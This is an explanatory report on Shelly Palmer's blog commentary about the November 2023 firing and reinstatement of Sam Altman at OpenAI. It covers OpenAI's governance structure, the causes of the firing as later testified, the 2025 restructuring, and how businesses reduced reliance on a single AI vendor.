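# Shelly Palmer's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

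## Who is Shelly Palmer, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Shelly Palmer is a technology commentator and business consultant who publishes a daily blog and newsletter for people who run companies. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Palmer wrote three mostly comic posts about OpenAI on 20, 21 and 22 November, and Altman had his job back by the third. The posts are too short to explain who Palmer is or who had the power to fire whom at OpenAI.

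### Palmer's business and readers

The blog is one part of a larger business. Palmer runs a consultancy, The Palmer Group, that advises Fortune 500 companies (the largest American companies by revenue). Palmer also comments on technology on television and offers executives a course on generative AI, software that produces text and images on request. Loughlin (2021), in *Media and Tech Thought Leader Joins Newhouse as Professor of Advanced Media*, announced that Palmer was joining Syracuse University's Newhouse School of Public Communications and would work with students on a new master's programme in media management. Loughlin calls Palmer one of the country's leading "gurus" in the field, language typical of a university press office.

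Executives who read a daily newsletter mostly want to know quickly whether the news changes anything for their own firm. AI risk had already come up on the blog in a May 2023 post, "Just How Dangerous is AI?". Palmer also sells advice on the technology the blog covers. The consulting probably gives Palmer a good idea of what large companies worry about, but it also does better when those companies believe that AI matters and that they need help with it. This is a reason to read the posts for Palmer's opinions and to take the facts about OpenAI from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the posts wrong.

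### OpenAI's structure in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. As Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Elon Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and others set it up to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and its stated goal at the time included being free from any need to earn a financial return. The directors soon concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted.

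OpenAI responded in March 2019 by creating a commercial arm that limited its investors' profits, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes, but each could collect only up to a set multiple of the money put in, and anything above that belonged to the charity. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The cap would therefore take effect only if the company was enormously successful. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

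The chain of control had several links. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, who work on tax and nonprofit law, trace it in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024):

- At the top stood the charity, OpenAI, Inc., with its board of directors.
- The charity owned and controlled a small management company, OpenAI GP LLC.
- The management company was general partner of OpenAI LP, which means that it ran the partnership while the other partners supplied money or labour. Outside investors and employees had their stakes here.
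- OpenAI LP was the majority owner of a further company, OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft was the minority owner. The management company ran this one too.

The two lower companies together made up the capped-profit company. Money came in through the bottom one, and the charity's directors ultimately decided who ran the organization.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, put in $1 billion in 2019 and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion, much of it in cloud computing rather than cash, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025). Accounts differ on what it got in return. Fried and Reiter say Microsoft held 49% of OpenAI LLC, while Fan and Nguyen describe a right to up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment. Either way, Microsoft had no seat on the board.

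This was very odd for a young technology company. Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, normally insist on board seats and use them to influence who runs the company. When investors lack that influence, it is usually because the founders have it. Newsday (2023) pointed out that founders at Google and at Facebook's parent Meta hold a special class of voting shares that gives them ultimate control over the board. Altman had neither investors on the board nor special voting shares to protect him. He held no shares in OpenAI directly, and the board, on which he had one vote, could dismiss him at will.

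Every investor signed a statement that OpenAI's duty to its Charter, a published set of principles, came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI advised them in the paperwork to think of the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their legal duty to the charity and its purposes. They also chose their own successors, so investors could not vote them out.

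OpenAI also tried to keep directors' personal finances from influencing their decisions. Under the 2019 rules, only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Fortune (2023), which had seen a map of the company's structure from late 2022, reported a stricter rule that barred all directors from holding a stake.

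Early in 2023 OpenAI's board had nine members. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year. That left six, which the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called an unusually small number for a company with a reported value of $80 billion. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a security research centre at Georgetown University.

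OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. That takes five votes on a board of nine but only four on a board of six, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had enough votes between them. They did not have to ask Microsoft or anyone else. The board "can essentially take decisions unilaterally", Karen Brenner of New York University told Confino (2023), in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

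The investors had other ways to apply pressure. OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, and Confino noted that Microsoft could withhold that computing power. Investors could also try to hold back future money, depending on the terms of their deals. The bylaws also couldn't stop staff from leaving.

### From the firing to the return

At noon in California on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with all the other directors except Brockman and learned that the board had removed him as chief executive and as a director. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision straight afterwards, saying that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that it no longer had confidence in him. The announcement gave no example of this. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

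In the same statement, the board removed Brockman as chair but kept him on as an employee. He resigned within hours. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was told about a minute before the announcement went out. He said publicly that day that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and to Murati.

Governance specialists were startled, mostly by how the board fired Altman. MacLellan (2023) reported in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* that one of them, Evan Epstein, could not see how a board held such a meeting without its chairman. Over the weekend, the company told employees that the firing resulted from a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board, and not from "malfeasance" or its safety practices. Outsiders had little other explanation during the crisis, and fuller accounts came later.

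By Saturday 18 November, Microsoft was privately pushing the board to bring Altman back. Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, were also pushing for his return, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating alongside him. The press reported that day that the directors were discussing his return and had agreed in principle to resign, but that a deadline then passed without a deal.

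During the dispute, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. A director replied that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". This was a defensible reading of OpenAI's documents, though it sounds irrational to anyone used to ordinary companies. The directors owed their duty to a charitable purpose, and the investors had accepted in writing that they might lose everything.

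Legal scholars have since disagreed about the directors' conduct. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz think the four directors acted responsibly if they believed they could no longer supervise Altman. Fried and Reiter consider the episode a failure even by the directors' own standards, because it endangered the investors and left the directors' side weaker. Both views can be right, since the first is about whether the directors had grounds to act and the second is about the outcome.

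On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, instead of Altman. Shear was the second interim chief in three days, and Murati went back to her old job. In a memo to staff the four directors stood by the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

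Within hours, Microsoft's Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join the company to lead a new AI research team. The news came around midnight in California, so some accounts date it to the 19th and others to the 20th. Microsoft was in a strong position because it already had an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology and now stood to get its people as well.

On Monday 20 November, nearly all the staff threatened in an open letter to the board to quit and go to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, Fried and Reiter count 700 from 770, and later tallies were higher. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and asked for two new lead independent directors, suggesting Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. Microsoft had assured them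 there were jobs for everyone.

Even Sutskever signed the letter, threatening to resign over a firing he had voted for three days earlier. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote on X (formerly Twitter) the same day.

It is unclear how much the letter shows about whether the firing was justified, because many of the signatories held stakes in the capped-profit company, and a planned share sale, led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of $86 billion, was in doubt while Altman was gone. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz argue that the protest might have meant more from people without that money at stake. The letter still worked as a threat, whatever the signatories' motives. The directors had the legal right to keep Altman out, but by Monday night they faced the prospect of running a company with almost no employees.

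In an interview that evening, Nadella said that Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI and would welcome anyone who wanted to leave it. He also said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes to how the board worked.

The crisis ended at 10:03 p.m. California time on Tuesday 21 November, early morning on the 22nd in New York, when OpenAI announced on X an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. Brockman returned as president. Neither he nor Altman regained his board seat, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, which left D'Angelo as the only one of the four still on the board.

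## What did Palmer write during the crisis, and was it right?

Palmer's surviving commentary on the crisis begins on Monday 20 November, the day of the staff letter. Each of the three posts uses a joke to frame the latest news, and on Palmer's own site they carry a note that generative AI helped to write them. SaskToday, a Canadian news site, also ran the Monday post, without the note and with a plug for Palmer's free course on generative AI. It is unclear which sentences the software wrote, so the exact wording deserves little weight. But Palmer published the factual claims under his own name, and most of them are easy to check.

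### "Where's Sam?" (20 November)

In *Where's Sam?*, Palmer cast the reader as a detective hunting for Altman in a game of hide-and-seek whose players made up the rules as they went along. He relayed the morning's news about Shear, Microsoft and the staff letter, warning that it was "all subject to change". He made fun of people who had spent the weekend guessing what Altman would do next, and near the end told readers there was "no point in speculating".

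Palmer's own answer to the question in the title was wrong. He wrote that "Sam and Greg have landed at Microsoft", and joked that Altman was already playing with his new toys there. Neither man started work at Microsoft. Fortune (2023) quoted Nadella that day as announcing that they "will be joining Microsoft", not that they had joined. Altman did intend to go. He recalled in a message on X, which appears in *OpenAI Rewind* (2023), that he "decided to join msft on sun evening".

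Other commentators made the same mistake. *A tale of two camps*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes it, and SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, wrote as if a "mass exodus" to Microsoft was already under way.

Microsoft's preparations were well advanced. The technology news site GeekWire later reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. On the Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, about a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. The papers were ready to file when the state office in Washington opened on Monday, so the subsidiary may not yet have legally existed when Palmer wrote that Altman was at Microsoft. Microsoft estimated that taking in OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the stakes they stood to lose.

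Nadella said in a deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing them to competitors would have been worse. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court in 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Palmer wrote that nearly 500 of about 700 employees had signed the staff letter, an early count that soon went out of date. His view of the letter's importance held up better. He described Shear's plans for the company but added that they might not matter because so many employees were threatening to leave. Within two days, Shear was gone and the staff had most of what they had demanded.

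He was also right that the firing shocked everyone who wasn't involved in it. Even Microsoft had almost no warning. GeekWire reported that Murati phoned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, slightly more notice than earlier accounts described.

### Why the board fired Altman

The board said publicly that Altman had not been candid with it. Palmer summarized this as "communication issues" and told readers that the phrase was public-relations code for "we're not telling you the real story". But he took seriously one sentence from Shear's announcement of his own appointment, which said that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety".

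This went against much of the talk at the time. For example, the blog Six Pixels relayed reports that the directors acted because of tension over how fast OpenAI was developing AI. It also described rumours that the company had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as a person.

Shear was an imperfect witness because he was new to the company and what he knew came from the directors. He said he had checked their reasoning before taking the job, but according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, he threatened to resign unless they gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Presumably they had told him their reasons without showing him proof.

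Later evidence supports what he wrote. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the firing, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the cause was a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors. It ruled out, as causes, concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. It concluded that the directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Fortune (2024) said the review absolved the board for firing Altman but also found that it shouldn't have fired him.

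The summary is a weak source on its own. OpenAI never published the full review, so outsiders can't tell what WilmerHale heard or how it weighed the evidence. Messages in the court documents also show that Altman himself proposed the three members of the new board and that Taylor handle the investigation. One of the three, D'Angelo, had voted to fire Altman, so the board was not made up only of his allies.

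The spring 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit was more informative because several of the people involved had to answer questions under oath. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. The process began when Sutskever came to her with his own concerns.

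Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the directors' request, he compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She added that others at OpenAI had started to copy the dishonesty.

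For example, Toner and McCauley got no notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and found out from screenshots on Twitter. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner said it didn't surprise her because she was used to the board knowing little. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months, but he accepted that he probably hadn't emailed them about the release.

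Altman rejected the general charge too. He told the court that he was honest and trustworthy, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he said he had not been trying to deceive the board. Nadella testified that the directors never gave him a specific explanation, and he suspected that "jealousies" played a part.

The former directors have an interest in defending their decision. Murati's testimony is harder to discount, because she had no vote and spent her weekend as interim chief trying to get Altman reinstated. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever has conflicting incentives, because he runs a rival AI company but also told the court that he owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7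 billion.

Palmer's joke about the "real story" was therefore only half right. The directors held back a great deal, including a 52-page dossier. After the firing, they also met Anthropic, a competing AI company, to discuss a proposal for it to merge with OpenAI and take over the leadership. The public did not yet know this on the Monday morning. But the reason the directors gave for the firing seems to have been the real one. WilmerHale concluded that the 17 November announcement described it accurately.

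Shear's sentence was worth picking out, as long as readers noticed the word "specific". The directors did not fire Altman over a particular model or safety decision, but safety was part of why his candour mattered to them. Directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them will struggle to judge whether a product is safe. McCauley doubted that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the commercial arm, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety "to get a lot higher". Sutskever said that Altman's conduct did not help with any grand goal, including creating safe AGI.

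### "Sam-I-Am" (21 November)

Palmer parodied Dr. Seuss in Tuesday's post, which is titled after a character in *Green Eggs and Ham*. When it appeared, nobody knew whether Altman would end up at Microsoft or back at OpenAI. Palmer also made two serious points, one about competition law and one about lawsuits.

Palmer suggested that Nadella might have acquired OpenAI's talent while bypassing the antitrust regulators. Regulators may take months to approve a large company's purchase of a smaller one, or may block it, whereas hiring people is much quicker. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so if it could also employ most of the staff, it would have most of what it could have gained by formally buying the company.

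Palmer's description of events was out of date by the end of the day, when OpenAI announced Altman's return. The legal point was a good one, but the loophole turned out to be narrower than it seemed. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, another start-up. The Competition and Markets Authority, the British regulator, decided that it could review the hiring as a merger, though it then cleared the deal. It would probably have wanted to review the hiring of some 700 people from OpenAI as well.

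Microsoft had reason to prefer what happened instead. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) argued the next day that Altman's return left the company less exposed to antitrust trouble. Microsoft remained OpenAI's partner without having to absorb it.

Palmer also forecast that OpenAI's investors would probably sue over the firing and would probably lose. No investor appears to have sued. Once Altman was back and the value of their stakes was no longer in immediate danger, they had little left to sue about. Palmer was wrong that lawsuits were coming, but the forecast is hard to score because investors might well have sued if the staff had left.

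The prediction that such suits would fail looks sound, because the documents the investors had signed would have weakened their case from the start. A judge might still have found a way around those documents.

The big lawsuit came instead from Elon Musk, a donor to OpenAI, who sued over what had become of the charity's purpose, not over lost profits. He lost, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported.

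### "The Reboot of OpenAI" (22 November)

Palmer wrote the last post within hours of the announcement that Altman was coming back. His joke this time was a chatbot prompt (the instruction a user types) for a screenplay about the crisis.

The post has two small mistakes, neither of which affects the rest of it. Palmer wrote that Shear had led OpenAI for 24 hours, but Shear took over on Sunday night and left on Tuesday night, which is about two days. Meyer put it at 72 hours. Palmer also called Bret Taylor, the new chair, the co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. ETCentric's *Altman Reinstated as CEO of OpenAI, Microsoft Joins Board* (2023) correctly described him as a former co-chief executive. Language models with old training data make this kind of error, but so do people writing in a hurry.

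The post was better in its forecast that Microsoft would enter OpenAI's governance structure. This was a fairly safe prediction, since Nadella had said on Monday that he wanted changes to how the board worked, and he called the new board only a "first essential step". About a week later, OpenAI gave Microsoft an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings and see confidential papers but not vote. Microsoft had pushed for the seat after the firing, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

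Microsoft already had more say than Palmer's word "enter" suggests. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change to the company's structure, needed the consent of a majority of the outside partners, weighted by how much money each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of that money, so it could veto these decisions, though it had no power over who ran OpenAI.

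On the Tuesday of the crisis, Microsoft also got some informal influence over the choice of directors. While negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella and other Microsoft executives to ask what they thought of possible candidates. GeekWire obtained the names when the court released a fuller version of the messages. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave Greene a "strong strong no".

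Musk's lawyers used the messages as evidence that Microsoft had too much influence over a charity. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored him. Microsoft's advice had mixed results. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board in 2024, but Larry Summers got a seat the same night Smith warned that he was "too risky". Although Microsoft had no vote, it seems to have had a lot of influence, and to have been better at keeping people off the board than at choosing who joined it.

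Microsoft gave up the observer seat in July 2024, after a little over seven months, saying that OpenAI had made "significant progress" and that the seat was no longer needed. Regulators were probably part of the reason. ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat* noted that antitrust scrutiny of AI partnerships was increasing, and Fortune's *Microsoft and Apple abandon board roles at OpenAI* (2024) reported that Apple had dropped its plans for a similar role at the same time. The seat carried no vote, so it was of little use to Microsoft if it helped regulators argue that Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

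The regulators let the partnership stand. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. The British authority took until March 2025 to decide that it could not review the partnership as a merger. It judged that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had never gained control.

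## What did Palmer say about control of OpenAI and about relying on it?

In November 2023, Palmer was concerned about how few people controlled the leading AI companies. The competition regulators asked a different question, whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Palmer didn't discuss OpenAI's nonprofit board until later, and wrote almost nothing during the crisis about what OpenAI's customers should do.

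### "Because there's a palace"

In *The Reboot of OpenAI*, Palmer wrote that the episode matters "because there's a palace", meaning the very small group of people who control the largest AI companies. This is the most serious point in the three posts, but Palmer proposed no remedy.

OpenAI's legal documents support the point, since they let four directors dismiss Altman without anyone else's permission. But within five days the staff and Microsoft, who had no vote on the board, forced those directors to give way.

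The palace comparison still fits even though 700 staff revolted, because they were choosing between two small groups of leaders. Their threat to quit was credible largely because Microsoft had promised to hire everyone. A few directors, executives and investors then negotiated the settlement, without OpenAI's users or the public whose interests the charity was supposed to protect.

On the Monday of the crisis, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine argued that the directors' legal power was worth little. *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quotes his argument that the board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, "but they have the money". Levine thought the directors could keep control of OpenAI's legal entities forever, but saw little point in that if everyone had left for Microsoft.

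Fortune's Jeremy Kahn had called the structure "basically a time bomb" a day earlier. OpenAI got most of its cash and computing power from Microsoft, so in Kahn's view it was giving Microsoft control that no formal document recorded. This slightly overstates Microsoft's control, because Microsoft couldn't prevent the firing. Its money helped it reverse the board's decision, but it also needed the staff, who could have stayed at OpenAI.

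Other charities own businesses without this kind of fight. Aspan cites Felix Salmon of Axios, who compared OpenAI with the clothing company Patagonia and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a nonprofit relies on the earnings of a commercial company. At OpenAI, the charity and the business had mismatched goals, and the charity depended on outside investors to fund its work.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, was alarmed that people with a financial interest in OpenAI were about to push out directors who had none and were supposed to look out for humanity. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman makes tech expert Gary Marcus*, reports his reaction on Sunday 19 November, when Altman's return already looked likely. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," Marcus wrote. Altman had used the same safeguard to reassure the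 public that summer, telling Bloomberg: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Marcus added that the mission was in danger only if the directors' concerns had some substance.

The closest match to Palmer's view came from the British think tank Chatham House. *The drama at OpenAI shows that AI governance remains in the hands* (2023) appeared on 21 November, the day before Palmer's post, and concluded that "a tiny cadre of technology leaders, billion-dollar companies and venture capitalists" was in control while regulation and public oversight lagged behind. It also credited OpenAI with some attempts to change this, including its support for a three-month project at Chatham House on democratizing AI.

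Marcus and Chatham House were worried about different things. Marcus's complaint suggests that OpenAI needed a board strong enough to resist its investors. But a stronger board would have left control with just as few people, though perhaps better ones. Chatham House's complaint points towards public regulation instead. Palmer's remark is compatible with both because it doesn't address the difficult question of who should control OpenAI.

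The remark still holds as a description. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, went public on 19 November 2026, but a few founders and trustees hold the deciding powers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, writes that the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors.

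### Nonprofit control

The three posts do not discuss whether a charity should control an AI company. Palmer addressed this in a later post, *The cost of AGI*, about a restructuring plan OpenAI published in December 2024. Palmer called the plan pragmatic and left open how it would affect the company's mission.

OpenAI (2024) presented the plan as a way to make the nonprofit "sustainable", with the business's success funding the charity. The commercial arm would run OpenAI's operations and become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

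"Pragmatic" fairly describes the financial side of the plan, since OpenAI still needed more money. But the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, which its directors had used to fire Altman only a year before.

Two former senior staff members were more concerned about this than Palmer. The Decoder (2024) reported criticism from Jan Leike, who had led research at OpenAI on keeping AI systems under human control, and Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy there. Both objected that ordinary charitable projects would replace the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Leike wrote that this was "not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI." He wanted the nonprofit to support safety research, AI governance and efforts to soften the effects on jobs.

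Palmer was right that nobody could know how the plan would affect the mission. The effect on control was much clearer, since the nonprofit would have had no more say than any other minority shareholder.

OpenAI gave up that part of the plan on 5 May 2025, when it announced that the nonprofit would continue to control the business (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, later obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to the restructuring.

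OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), OpenAI's chair valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27%. The remaining 47% went to current and former employees and other investors, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Completes Split into Two Entities*. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032 but lost its exclusive right to supply cloud computing, according to Fortune (2025).

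The most detailed assessment comes from a campaign that had opposed the original plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the old structure, the December 2024 plan and the final result. Its main findings are:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full control of management | Only the powers of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can block releases on safety grounds |
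| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, with no right to profits above the caps | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years |

The campaign called the result a "substantial improvement" on the plan but still considered it contrary to the charity's mission. This is fairly strong evidence that the concessions mattered, because the campaign had no reason to flatter OpenAI.

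The Foundation's most important power is over safety. A committee of its board can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop the release of a model, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot also be a director of the business. The directors of the business must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, but they can also weigh the shareholders' interests on other matters, such as lobbying.

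The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, but it shares the power to remove them with the other shareholders. A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, though the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes matched the October 2025 stakes, the other shareholders would hold 74% of the votes. To remove a director without the Foundation's support, they would need about nine-tenths of those votes, including Microsoft's. In 2023, Microsoft had no formal way to remove a director.

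On paper, the Foundation could still bring about a firing like the one in 2023 by replacing the directors of the business with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. This looks unlikely, because in November 2025 all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so they would have to remove themselves or their colleagues. The campaign warned that the Foundation's power would be "effectively meaningless" if directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the business. It also worried that the right to extra shares would reward the Foundation for moving fast when it ought to be careful.

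The new structure also doesn't fix the weakness Levine described, because staff can still leave and OpenAI still needs other people's money. It does give state officials a larger role. The attorneys general can act if the Foundation neglects its duties, and their offices can meet with senior executives at least every quarter. This is probably the biggest change in the control of OpenAI since Palmer wrote about it, because it gives people outside the industry a regular view of how the company is run.

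In July 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY were joining OpenAI's boards ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027. That month Catherine Bracy, who had campaigned for California to intervene in the restructuring, explained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) that a special "Class N" share lets the Foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. The charity could therefore sell shares to raise cash and still keep control, but future shareholders could own almost the entire company without being able to choose its board.

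Musk sued to have the court reverse OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft.

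PBS reported that Musk vowed to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and plenty of evidence supported the jury's answer. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so it neither supports nor undermines Palmer's description of the plan as pragmatic.

### Customers' reliance on OpenAI

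During the crisis, Palmer's only remark about OpenAI's service to its customers was that ChatGPT and the APIs, which let other companies' software use OpenAI's models, still worked. This was true, and probably the first thing many of Palmer's readers wanted to know.

OpenAI gave customers the same assurance. Its operations chief, Brad Lightcap, wrote on the Monday that its products were "operational and secure" (Wahba, 2023, *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*). Microsoft's Nadella went further the next day in a podcast interview quoted by the trade publication CIO Dive. He said Microsoft's customers would have nothing to worry about even if OpenAI disappeared, because Microsoft had the rights and the computing power to carry on alone.

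But customers also had to consider that OpenAI might struggle in the following months to keep its services reliable or develop new ones if most of its staff left. Morgan Stanley, which used OpenAI's technology to help wealth managers with research, and the payments company Stripe, which used it against fraud, could not switch suppliers quickly.

Other commentators gave advice that Palmer did not. Wahba told companies never to rely too heavily on one supplier, especially one whose fortunes depended so much on its chief executive. GlobeSt (2023), a news site for the property industry, said businesses needed strategies that went beyond any single vendor. Verdict advised them to avoid lock-in "at all costs" and to choose a model for each task instead of buying the most famous one.

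As Altman returned, Jaclyn Rice Nelson, who runs the AI consultancy Tribe AI, predicted in *What the OpenAI Drama Taught us About Enterprise AI* that companies would use several models and cloud providers. Rice Nelson had a commercial interest in this, since complicated systems create work for consultants. Palmer had much the same incentive but did not use the crisis to recommend several vendors.

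Analysts who advise companies on technology had more specific suggestions. Jason Wong of the research firm Gartner told CIO Dive that his firm had advised clients to start with small contracts and add to them later. Shorter contracts were less attractive because suppliers tend to charge more for them. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group said that most customers check a supplier's security but miss its other risks. Few would have thought to ask who could fire OpenAI's chief executive. A company that relies on one AI supplier also relies on the few people who control it, though Palmer did not make this connection.

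Wahba cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about 100 OpenAI clients had approached Anthropic by the Monday, and others had contacted Google and the Canadian company Cohere. But an enquiry takes little effort, and OpenAI later said it had lost no customers during the crisis. Both claims can be true if companies added a second supplier without leaving OpenAI.

Examples from the next few weeks suggest this. PYMNTS, summarizing a Wall Street Journal report of 5 January 2024, reported that Walmart encouraged its technology staff to use an internal platform that could run models from several companies. If one supplier had trouble, Walmart could switch to another. As soon as the crisis began, the head of Aviatrix, a cloud networking company, checked whether its AI tools depended on OpenAI alone. They didn't, because Aviatrix already used other companies' models.

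The venture capital firm a16z estimated that closed models, which customers can use but not download, had 80% to 90% of the market in 2023, and that most of that share was OpenAI's. By early 2024, every large company in its survey was testing more than one family of models, a co-author told Fortune (2024). But testing a model is a much smaller commitment than building a product on it.

A more recent chart of actual use, in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026), shows the share of large companies running three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. Stephen Messer, an entrepreneur, argues that businesses should avoid depending on the big AI companies, so the chart suits his case. Still, relying on a single vendor now looks much less common among large companies than it was in 2023.

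It is hard to know how much of this was due to the crisis. PYMNTS reports that companies were already moving towards several suppliers because they wanted cheaper and more specialized models, and Rice Nelson says the best companies had been experimenting with several before that week. The crisis probably gave them another reason to continue, but better competing models would have led them to do so anyway.

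Running several models doesn't always make it easy to leave one. Messer compares the problem to Oracle's databases. Any database can run SQL, the standard language for handling stored data, but Oracle also offered its own extension, and customers wrote decades of business rules in it. To leave Oracle, they would have had to rewrite all that code. A company could have the same problem with AI if it built its software around features that only one supplier offers, even if it also paid two others.

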